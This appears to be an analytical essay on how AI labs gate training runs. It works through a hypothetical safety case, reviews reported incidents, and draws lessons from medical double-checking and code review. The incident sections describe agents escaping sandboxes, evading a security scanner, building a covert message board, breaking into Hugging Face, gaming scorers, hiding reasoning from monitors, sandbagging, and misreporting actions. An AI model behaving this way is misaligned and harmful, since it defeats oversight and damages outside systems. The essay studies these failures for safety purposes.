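The team claims that it checked 2,000 attempts from a trial run, found cheating in 12, and adjusted the grader to penalise it. It also claims that a checkpoint it let try to break out of the sandbox failed all 300 times, and that the monitor caught 190 of the 200 attacks the team staged to test it.

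The critic begins with the cheating. Twelve cases in 2,000 is 0.6%, which would mean 3,000 cases in the full run. The grader penalises only the kinds of cheating the team recognised, so it may teach the model to cheat in ways nobody has noticed yet.

The critic then asks how much the 300 failed escapes prove. If something never happens in *n* independent tries, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its true rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Here that is 3/300, or 1%. Suppose the model seriously tries to escape in one of every 1,000 tasks, which makes 500 tries over the run. At the upper limit, 1% of these succeed, so the run produces five escapes. The monitor misses 5% of attacks, which leaves

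500 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.25

unnoticed escapes per run, or one in every four runs of this kind.

That figure is pessimistic about the sandbox, but it is also optimistic because multiplying the numbers assumes that the sandbox and the monitor fail independently. The critic points out that nobody attacked the package cache. If the model took control of it, it might leave the sandbox through the cache and disguise its traffic as ordinary downloads, which the monitor ignores. One flaw would then defeat both protections. The team also tested only one agent at a time. The objection is plausible because Engadget reports that OpenAI's own test agents found ways out of the virtual machines that isolated them and sent each other signals through a processor's cache, which they read by measuring loading times.

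An escape can do damage even if the monitor detects it. Under the August targets, an alert could take 30 minutes to arrive and staff could take another 30 to decide what to do, so the model might be outside for an hour.

The team replies that it will attack the package cache and repeat the escape test 3,000 times with its newest checkpoint. If every attempt fails, the upper limit drops from 1% to 0.1%. The team concedes that the model will be more capable in week six than any checkpoint available to test now, and offers to pause training each week to repeat the tests.

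The cheating alone would probably not justify a veto, since the team can return to an earlier checkpoint if it gets worse. Starting the run before testing the package cache would justify one, because nobody can undo a break-in at another company. If a serious break-in would be a hundred times as bad as a delay, the threshold for stopping under the earlier formula is a probability of about 1%, so a head of safety who put the chance at 3% should refuse, even though the run would most likely go well.

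### Who picks the critic?

卜's account does not identify who chooses the critic. If the training team's leader does, they can choose someone agreeable or too busy to read the case closely. Even a conscientious critic who belongs to the team has to keep working with the people who wrote the case, and may share the credit when the model succeeds.

There are still good reasons to choose an insider. Someone who works on the training system is more likely to know that the package cache exists and that nobody has tested it. Assigning the criticism also means that nobody has to volunteer for it. The team's written reply then shows the senior leaders which objections the team answered and which it avoided.

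The assignment can't help much if critics fear for their jobs. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who believe they were fired for speaking publicly about the dangers of AI. The company maintains that they mishandled sensitive information and that it fired nobody for raising safety concerns. It also said it strongly supports their requests for open discussion and safety auditing. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, expected the dismissals to discourage others from speaking, whichever account was true.

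### Vetoes and launch dates

The people who can veto a training run may also be the ones who most want it to go ahead. IT之家 lists research leads and research vice presidents among those in charge of training runs, and the same positions carry a veto, so a leader might be deciding whether to stop their own project.

The head of safety may not be much freer. aidatumpoint, in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, reported that OpenAI merged safety and research under one vice president, who reports to the chief research officer. In this structure, a head of safety who vetoes a run may be blocking something their own superiors planned. The merger could help safety staff hear about a risky run earlier, since they would work closely with researchers. But the veto holders all work for the company that benefits from the run, so they fail at least one of the requirements for independence.

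Launch dates have influenced such decisions before. In *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), two employees say they warned top executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, and were told that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. David Robinson, who helped draft the Preparedness Framework and has since left the company, wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next". Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* also carried OpenAI's reply that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The company had just cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over poor results in alignment tests, at some commercial cost.

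OpenAI's remedy for the conflict is to count safety in performance reviews. But if the reviews give launches more weight than safety cases, a leader can still do better by approving a risky run. Everyone sees a delay immediately, whereas a leader who approves a risky run usually faces no consequences. Mowshowitz would prefer to add vetoes for the board and for members of the technical staff, so that the power doesn't rest with one level of management. More vetoes would also delay more runs, including safe ones.

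The automatic pause avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on anyone's courage, but it can fail. In September, the monitoring system alerted staff but failed to end the run automatically as it should have, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's summary of Robinson's account. Under the new rule, a run pauses if nobody acknowledges the alert, so an employee who acknowledges it and then hesitates could keep the run going. It would be safer to pause every such run unless someone shows within the time limit that the alert is false. In August, OpenAI already expected its staff to pause runs this way by hand.

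### How much evidence is enough?

None of the published accounts of OpenAI's guidelines gives a probability of harm above which a run may not start. In the invented run, one leader could accept 300 failed escapes while another demanded 3,000, and both would have followed the procedure. OpenAI says that each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody predicted, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. In November it added that it judges the protections together and relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of the model's alignment. This is sensible as long as the protections don't share a weakness like the package cache.

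Mowshowitz worries about what he calls the "enumeration pattern", in which a team lists the risks it can think of, answers each one, and concludes that the run is safe without addressing any it didn't list. He thinks fully adopting the guidelines would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempted escape as an incident even if the sandbox holds. Attempts are far more common than successful escapes, so counting them would also give the team an incident rate it could estimate from actual training.

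Others would set a stricter standard. Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that a company should only run RL if it can guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems, and that the difficulty of giving this guarantee is the company's problem. Mowshowitz would tolerate some expected damage if OpenAI could pay for it and did. The disagreement is partly about who should bear the risk of an experiment. If an agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital never agreed to take part, and compensation may not repair the harm.

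Outside assessors may provide better evidence for later runs. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to examine its models during training and internal use (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). METR will examine the company's largest RL run so far for misbehaviour that existing tests and monitors may have missed. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, will test claims such as the claim that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that they will have less access than Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised.

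OpenAI has since proposed standards for the whole industry. On 30 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), it called for developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

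Perplexity suits pretraining better than RL. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. RL is one of the main ways models learn to reason like this, so an RL run could make a model much more capable without moving it across a threshold based on perplexity alone. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other evaluations, but it left open how the thresholds would be enforced and what role governments might play.

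## What have the companies' own gates missed, and what have they stopped?

OpenAI's rules for approving training runs are too new to judge by their results, but its older reviews missed several serious problems between April 2025 and September 2026. At least twice, a test stopped work before anything had gone wrong. Most of the details come from the companies, which decide what to disclose.

### The GPT-4o update

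In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Researchers call this eagerness to please sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the review the update had passed. OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, and experienced staff used the model to judge how it felt. In an A/B test, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and measured their reactions. Safety tests could block the launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used tests for deception mainly to track progress.

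The automated results looked good and the trial users liked the update. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy either, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI launched the update based on the automated results and the trial users' response, despite the testers' impressions.

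The launch began on 24 April. By Sunday the 27th it was clear that the model was misbehaving, so OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One rewarded the model during training for answers users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A reviewer could have been right to approve each change separately and still have missed their combined effect.

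Two of the four conditions for stopping a problem were not met. The evidence included no measure of sycophancy, which may even have improved the update's A/B test results, because people often like being flattered. The testers raised their unease, but the people with authority didn't act on it. It is hard to delay a launch over a vague impression when every number looks good, so another executive with the same results might well have made the same choice.

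OpenAI added sycophancy tests to the process and promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them precisely and the A/B test results are good. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try certain updates early.

### Rewards based on written reasoning

In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that automated graders had been given access to models' chains of thought in some of the RL training for its recent models, which isn't supposed to happen. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the disclosure in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

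OpenAI discovered the mistake only after it built a system to detect this kind of grading automatically and scanned its previous runs. Whoever approved those runs presumably believed that the graders couldn't see the reasoning. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, exposing the chain of thought in 8% of RL episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to Redwood Research.

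OpenAI concluded that the training had probably done little damage. It found no easily measured effect on the grades, and its score for how well the chain of thought reveals misbehaviour stayed fairly constant. It also repeated the training of a smaller case, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found that the score didn't change, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research mostly agreed, and wrote that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying these models. Its remaining worry was about scale. A frontier run might involve ten trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. If the chain of thought swayed 1% of the grades in the affected 1.5%, the number of tokens involved would be

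0.01 × 0.015 × 10,000,000,000,000 = 1.5 billion.

That might be enough to teach a model something without shifting the averages OpenAI measured. The reviewer put the chance at about 3% that the models had learned to leave out signs of power-seeking goals or other worrying thoughts. Monitors could probably still catch such a model taking a harmful action, but researchers would lose evidence about its goals. The problem could also spread to new models, because companies train them partly on the output of old ones.

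The flaw never appeared in the evidence, so none of the later conditions applied. Extra reviewers who read only the training plan would not have helped, because the plan may have been fine and the software wrong. OpenAI's detection system addresses this by checking what the run does. Redwood Research thought the system might reliably solve this particular problem, but warned that companies need to catch such errors before they affect several frontier models.

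### A model that worked for days

In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the gate was a set of tests before internal use, followed by a limited, monitored trial. The tests did not capture how the model behaved on long tasks.

In one evaluation, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model, which is the goal of a public contest. OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for a submission to the public code site GitHub, and the model followed those. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, a step on which earlier models had given up, and then submitted its work. The episode seems to have been harmless, but OpenAI could not undo it. Although the company closed the submission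 quickly, other contestants had already seen the method, and several later records cited it.

On another task, the model tried to get private solutions that other systems had submitted. When a security scanner blocked it, it disguised what it was doing and openly explained that it wanted to get around the scanner. Safeguards that judge one action at a time are poorly suited to this, because each step in an unacceptable sequence can look acceptable.

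The tests before internal use didn't show the problem, so the first condition failed. The monitored trial then worked as intended, as staff saw what was happening and access was paused. OpenAI built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session.

To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One of the misses was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to kill on its machine, but it timed out. The low rating is fair given the outcome, though the attempt was perhaps more serious.

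OpenAI restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention since. On the same day, its investigators connected agents from its cybersecurity evaluations to a break-in at another company.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. It had put the agents in a sandbox it had tested, but had left off many of the safeguards it uses for customers in order to measure what the models could do.

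No published account describes a formal approval for each evaluation, so the relevant gates were the decisions to continue or restart. Staff had several opportunities to stop the activity, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents were supposed to work separately, but they had turned an internal software service into a message board.

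| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Work continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using the board to move through the network | On-call staff decided that the evaluation need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out the software service | Security staff closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed |
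| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity involving credentials | OpenAI began to stop the ExploitGym runs |

By 8 July the agents had a new message board and internet access. Three days later they broke into Hugging Face, where they eventually ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its agents were involved. The agents had meanwhile entered OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Axios described a separate test on 19 July, in which another internal model found access material left behind by earlier agents and used it to make itself an administrator. An approver who considers one run in isolation could easily miss the danger posed by such leftover material.

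All four conditions failed at some point. OpenAI monitored the chain of thought in many of its training runs but not in these evaluations, so part of the evidence was missing. The staff who investigated the June alert saw the message board but apparently did not recognise how serious it was, and they let the evaluation continue. At least two groups of employees had come across the board, but OpenAI's leaders did not know about it when they dealt with the July outage, so the restart went ahead without their knowing the most important fact about the problem.

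Some of the danger was visible in the evaluation. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. A reviewer could have asked what a very persistent model would do with a task it could not solve. OpenAI also found that during one training run, agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. A checkpoint review that measured this behaviour might have caught the trend.

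OpenAI later measured this tendency directly by giving models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placing decoy systems nearby that they could attack instead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face incident, went after the decoys in 56% of the tests when its usual safeguards were off. Its successor, Astra, never did. Sol's result suggests that an earlier test of this kind could have revealed the risk, though such a test is much easier to design after the event. Astra's result is less conclusive, since a model may avoid a decoy because it recognises it as one.

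OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible but somewhat generous, because its investigators had used the incident to make the monitors better at recognising this behaviour. An alert also might not have led staff to stop the evaluation, which they left running after receiving one on 27 June.

Outsiders have checked only part of OpenAI's account. METR and Redwood Research studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 had joined the attack, most often to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI limited the investigation to 7–13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and June. The investigators'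 agreement with OpenAI also excluded the quality of the company's safeguards and of its own investigation. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI alone. It is credible because it embarrasses the company, but nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed that it is complete.

OpenAI isolated the main model's parameters so that nobody could use them, and extended its monitoring of written reasoning to evaluations like these. It also began writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. A month later, it proposed safety cases and vetoes for training runs.

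### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta had also found their models hacking real systems during pre-release tests. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the Anthropic models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and the incidents dated back to April. Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed its own.

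Anthropic attributed the breaches to misconfigured evaluations, which suggests that the first condition failed. If an approver wrongly believed that the tests were sealed off from the outside world, they were judging a different test from the one that took place. The public accounts don't establish whether anyone reviewed the configuration, or whether an employee raised a concern between April and July. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic wrote that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks.

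### The Deployment Safety Board

A review can also fail because nobody asks for it. Before GPT-4 came out, OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models for major risks before release. Former insiders later alleged that some versions of GPT-4 had not gone through its review.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an unreleased GPT-4 in a version of Bing in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used the model. After the newspaper published the story, the company conceded that some tests had used an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

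The other allegations concern Sam Altman. Keach Hagey's biography of him, *The Optimist* (2025), reports that he told OpenAI's directors in 2022 that the safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found that it had approved only one. Hagey also reports that Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers did not think a later version, GPT-4 Turbo, needed the board's review. The company's top lawyer told Murati he had never said that. Toner voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 and Murati had complained about him to the directors, so neither is a neutral witness. Microsoft's concession is stronger evidence because it went against the company's interest.

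If these accounts are correct, the safety board could not have caught a problem in the versions it did not review. Requiring proof of approval before a job can run, as OpenAI's Control Room now does for research, makes this kind of bypass harder, but it would not have stopped a partner that already had its own copy of the model.

### The hold on OpenAI's largest run

OpenAI's longest known delay to a training run followed both an incident and a test. Immediately after discovering the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from working on any job that could run code or use tools with internet access. It then examined each type of job separately before letting it resume. The two-week pause in RL training followed. Because the break-in prompted these measures, they aren't evidence that the earlier gates worked.

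OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to establish whether a model has reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, at which it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 6 August, after several days of evaluations and some expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule this out for Astra, a model it was still developing. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company was pausing all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

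All four conditions appear to have held here. The tests showed the danger, staff recognised and reported it, and someone with authority acted within a day. It also helped that OpenAI acted before it had proof. OpenAI later tested Astra on 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities, because the model might have seen older ones in its training data, and Astra discovered two flaws that nobody had known about. In a separate expert assessment, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level.

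OpenAI gave both the break-in and the Astra results as reasons for slowing down, and it is impossible to tell whether either alone would have been enough. The largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI wrote that it restarted the run once new safety and security requirements were in place, while some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. It did not say who approved the restart or what results they had needed to see.

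OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming the model's Critical rating. The framework allows the release of such a model if its safeguards are good enough. The test changed the conditions under which OpenAI worked on Astra and delayed its release by some weeks, but it didn't lead the company to abandon the model.

#### The alignment test before internal use

OpenAI also introduced a gate between training and staff use, which its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes as "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". A model that fails should not reach the company's own staff and systems, where the long-running model had caused trouble. OpenAI doesn't specify the pass mark or who decides, and there is no public example of the evaluation blocking a model, so there is no public evidence yet that the gate works.

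Such a gate also depends on the model behaving normally when tested. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. Astra could also underperform in evaluations without being caught when OpenAI instructed it to. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol, but passing a test is weaker evidence when a model is better at hiding its behaviour.

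### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest case of a gate stopping a model before an incident is GPT-6.1 Astra, an upgrade that OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by Mowshowitz, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken, and it was more inclined to continue a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Researchers raised these concerns during internal testing, and OpenAI cancelled the release.

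OpenAI said the decision was separate from its pause in training after the September incident. The cancellation therefore seems to be a case in which people noticed and reported evidence of a flaw, and the company acted before the model reached the public.

Testers had doubts in this case, as they had about the GPT-4o update. In 2025 they had only an impression to set against good results, whereas in 2026 the test results also showed that the model had become worse. Two cases can't establish that this measurement led to the different outcome. Between the two, OpenAI had also promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, and it had just been through a summer of embarrassing incidents.

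OpenAI gave up less than it might seem, because it already had a strong model on sale in Astra, which was less than a month old. Altman described the decision as a normal part of business, because the upgrade would not have been good for users. OpenAI also hoped to continue RL training from the same base model, so the gate stopped a release but not the underlying project. No public case shows a reviewer refusing a large training run at the proposal stage, before anything had gone wrong or any test had revealed a problem.

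### Which conditions failed

The table lists the cases by the condition that failed. "Evidence" means the material approvers received did not show the flaw, and "action" means nobody with authority acted on a concern in time. The table includes the September incident, in which staff acknowledged an alert but were slow to stop the run.

| Case | Failed condition | What brought the problem to light |
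|---|---|---|
| Graded reasoning at OpenAI | Evidence | A later scan of old runs |
| Long-running model | Evidence | Incidents during monitored use |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Evidence, as far as is known | Not clear from public accounts |
| GPT-4 and the Deployment Safety Board | Evidence, because the board was not asked | Former insiders |
| GPT-4o update | Evidence and action | Experience after release |
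| Hugging Face break-in | All four, at different times | A security alert, after the break-in |
| September 2026 training run | Action, which came late | A monitor |
| Internal work on Astra, August 2026 | None known | A test at a gate |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | None known | A test at a gate |

Missing evidence is the most common failure in the table, but this may partly reflect what companies are willing to disclose. Admitting that a test did not exist is less embarrassing than admitting that a manager ignored a warning. There may also be no record for an investigator to find if an employee notices a flaw and decides not to mention it.

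The table is not enough to calculate a miss rate, which also depends on how many flawed runs the gates caught. No company appears to publish how many runs it has reviewed, refused or changed. Seven of the nine cases are failures. The miss rate would be 50% if the companies' gates had caught seven serious problems in total over the same period, including the two in the table, and 10% if they had caught 63. The true number of catches could be much higher than two, because a proposal that a manager turned down in a meeting would normally never become public.

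The number of misses is also uncertain. OpenAI found the graded reasoning only because it built a tool to look for it, and old runs may contain other undiscovered errors. OpenAI has also published unusually detailed accounts of its failures, while a company that investigated less and disclosed nothing would not appear in the table. OpenAI's prominence there therefore doesn't show that its gates are worse than its competitors'.

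## What does a supervisor's signature add?

The simplest approval comes from the person who directs the work. A professor approves a student's experiment this way, and a research lead can approve a training run before any safety group sees the plan.

Supervisor sign-off is partly a form of teaching. The supervisor has usually done similar work and knows where it tends to go wrong. They also know the author, including which parts of the job that person rushes. This helps them ask questions an outsider wouldn't think of, such as why the team changed the grader after the last trial run. The author learns from the question and may catch the next mistake alone. The supervisor also answers for the result, so they have a reason to look closely.

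The same closeness can weaken the check. If someone's last ten projects went well, their supervisor will probably read the eleventh less carefully. The supervisor also has a stake in the project's success, and so a reason not to look too hard. Busy supervisors often read a summary instead of the work, written by the person whose mistakes they are supposed to find. A junior with doubts may hesitate to contradict someone who decides on their promotion.

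### Closer supervision of junior doctors

In teaching hospitals, senior doctors called attending physicians are responsible for the work of residents, who are training in a specialty, and interns, who are in their first year. *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety* (Finn, Metlay and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of whether more supervision would reduce medical errors. The nine-month trial took place at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, according to a summary by Ciarkowski, a hospital doctor.

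Twenty-two attending physicians each supervised junior teams in two ways, in random order. Under standard supervision, they were available but didn't join the team's work rounds. Under increased supervision, they joined the rounds for patients who were already in the hospital. Since every physician did both, differences in their skill are unlikely to explain the results.

The teams made 107.6 errors per 1,000 patient-days under standard supervision and 91.1 under increased supervision. The second rate is 15% lower, but if closer supervision made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in five. The trial covered 1,259 patients and may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Both groups had a supervisor, so the trial can't show what would happen without one.

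The effects on the trainees were clearer. Teams spent the same time discussing patients, but interns spoke for 55 minutes instead of 64 when an attending physician was there. The share of residents who felt autonomous fell from 97% to 58%. Attending physicians rated the quality of care higher when they had joined the rounds, so a supervisor's impression that their involvement helped is weak evidence that it did. Supervisors rely on juniors to mention their doubts, and juniors who speak less have fewer chances to do so. However, Finn and colleagues did not report whether the interns left out anything important.

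Supervision may not bring a trainee's work up to the supervisor's standard. *Primary anesthesia provider characteristics and risk factors for intraoperative medication errors* reviewed past surgical cases at one hospital and found medication errors in about 0.1% of them. The risk was markedly higher when a supervised trainee gave the anaesthetic than when an attending physician did. The cases were not randomly assigned, and the comparison doesn't show how the trainees would have done unsupervised.

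### Two nurses, one medicine

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the right drug and dose from the patient's chart without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse reveals the answer, for example by asking, "Is this five millilitres?" The second nurse then tends to see what they expect. A supervisor who reads a team's conclusion before its evidence is primed in much the same way.

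Double-checking is widely used, but there is little good evidence that it works. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), a review of 13 studies, rated only three as good quality. One of these linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no significant link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed double-checking rules. None of the 13 measured harm to patients, and few separated independent checks from primed ones, in which the second checker is told what to expect.

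The review includes a simulation by Douglass and colleagues in which 33% of nurse pairs who had to double-check noticed a wrong dose, compared with 9% of those who didn't have to. The two groups handled different drugs, so the comparison is less certain. In some pairs, the second nurse wrongly reassured a colleague who had voiced a concern.

A children's hospital in Sydney required independent checks for most medicines, and its policy explained step by step how to do them. In 2016 researchers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses there. Of the 3,563 doses that required a double-check, only 36, or 1%, received an independent one. Another 92.5% received a primed check. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without. These rates are high because the researchers counted every departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except errors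 in timing.

An inspector who counted completed checks at this hospital would have concluded that nurses followed the policy almost perfectly. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, makes the more general point that a record of a completed check doesn't establish that anyone checked independently. A research lead's signature on a run has the same limitation if the record doesn't include what they examined.

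When double-checking was optional, the Sydney nurses made 29 errors per 100 doses with a second check and 37 without one, even though nearly all of these checks were primed too. The nurses who asked for a check may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. But less experienced nurses asked more often, so some may have asked because they were unsure. A supervisor may likewise add more when a worried junior asks for help than when the rules require a signature on everything.

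#### When the second check is independent

The Sydney researchers saw too few independent checks to judge whether they work. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised trial published in March 2026, tested this directly. Working in pairs, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals gave medicines in simulations with planted errors. Sometimes they checked alone, and sometimes they had an independent second check.

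| Nurses | Errors found with a single check | Errors found with an independent double-check |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% |

Experienced nurses found many more errors with a second check, but less experienced nurses did not, and their apparent decline could be due to chance. They also found 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Psychologists call this social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when someone else shares the task.

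The junior usually checks a run before the supervisor signs off, and an engineer who expects the research lead to read the configuration may go over it less carefully. The lead may be less careful too if a safety group will see the run next. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes experiments in which people who monitored an automated chemical plant checked its decisions less when they had a partner.

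The 2026 trial concludes that independent double-checking may be unsuitable as a universal rule, partly because it added about five minutes to each set of medicines. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* is more favourable and includes evidence on how to design a check. In one simulation, nurses using a checklist caught 15% of cases in which the medicine was about to go to the wrong patient. When the checklist specifically prompted them to verify the patient's identity, they caught 80%.

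### What code reviewers find

Code review is closer to approving a training run, since both involve reading a technical document someone else wrote. Before a change enters a company's software, another developer reads it and comments.

*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reports that at Microsoft, where the three worked, only about 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect, while at least half were about keeping the code easy to maintain. The blog Entropic Thoughts objected that the 15% figure is misleading because it doesn't measure the share of bugs that reviewers catch. If a reviewer makes 20 comments and three of them identify the only three bugs, the reviewer has caught every bug even though only 15% of the comments concern defects.

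Another of their findings supports supervisor sign-off. Developers whose code was reviewed found 33% of comments useful when the reviewer had never worked with that part of the code before, and about 67% by the reviewer's third review of it. A research lead who has reviewed similar runs should therefore have an advantage over a stranger. The advantage may shrink for big changes, because reviews became less useful once a change involved 20 or more files. Czerwonka and colleagues also observed that people's standing in the team's hierarchy influenced the outcome.

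#### A planted vulnerability

To measure how often reviewers miss a flaw, researchers have to know where it is. For *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) therefore planted one in about 140 lines of code and asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review it. The reviewers had everything they needed to find the flaw on the screen, but they weren't told that the study was about security.

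Each participant received one of two versions. The first contained an SQL injection vulnerability, which lets an attacker type database commands into a field meant for ordinary data. The second failed to reject negative numbers, which a user could exploit. Both flaws came from failing to check what users enter, but only the first looks like a textbook attack.

Of the 80 people who reviewed code with the SQL injection, 52 found it (65%). Only 14 of the 66 who reviewed code with the less familiar flaw found it (21%). Braz and colleagues then told those who had missed the flaw in their code that it contained a vulnerability and invited them to look again. This time 13 of 28 found the SQL injection, but only 7 of 52 found the other flaw. The remaining 60 participants missed the problem even after the warning.

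Some who succeeded the second time said they had first been looking for ordinary programming mistakes. Eight of those who missed the unfamiliar flaw had found another planted bug, a harmless-looking one, and mistaken it for the vulnerability. A reviewer who has found something may stop searching too soon. The participants were volunteers with no responsibility for the code. A supervisor who would have to answer for a break-in might try harder, but effort can't fully replace knowing what to look for.

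#### Who wrote it, and what the reviewer reads first

Reviewers also respond to the author's reputation. At Google, an analysis of more than two million code reviews found that senior engineers had about 62% lower odds of facing strong pushback than junior ones. Their code may have been better. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) tested whether seniority itself influences reviewers by showing them identical code and changing only the author's job title. The title affected the ratings, and by a rough estimate this bias could account for a third of the gap at Google. In a scientific conference experiment cited in *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (2017), reviewers who could see authors' names were 1.76 times as likely to recommend papers by famous authors.

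In supervisor sign-off, the reviewer normally outranks the author, so this bias could make a research lead stricter with a new employee. The bias is more dangerous when the author is a highly regarded engineer, or when a lead writes part of the configuration and asks a team member to check it.

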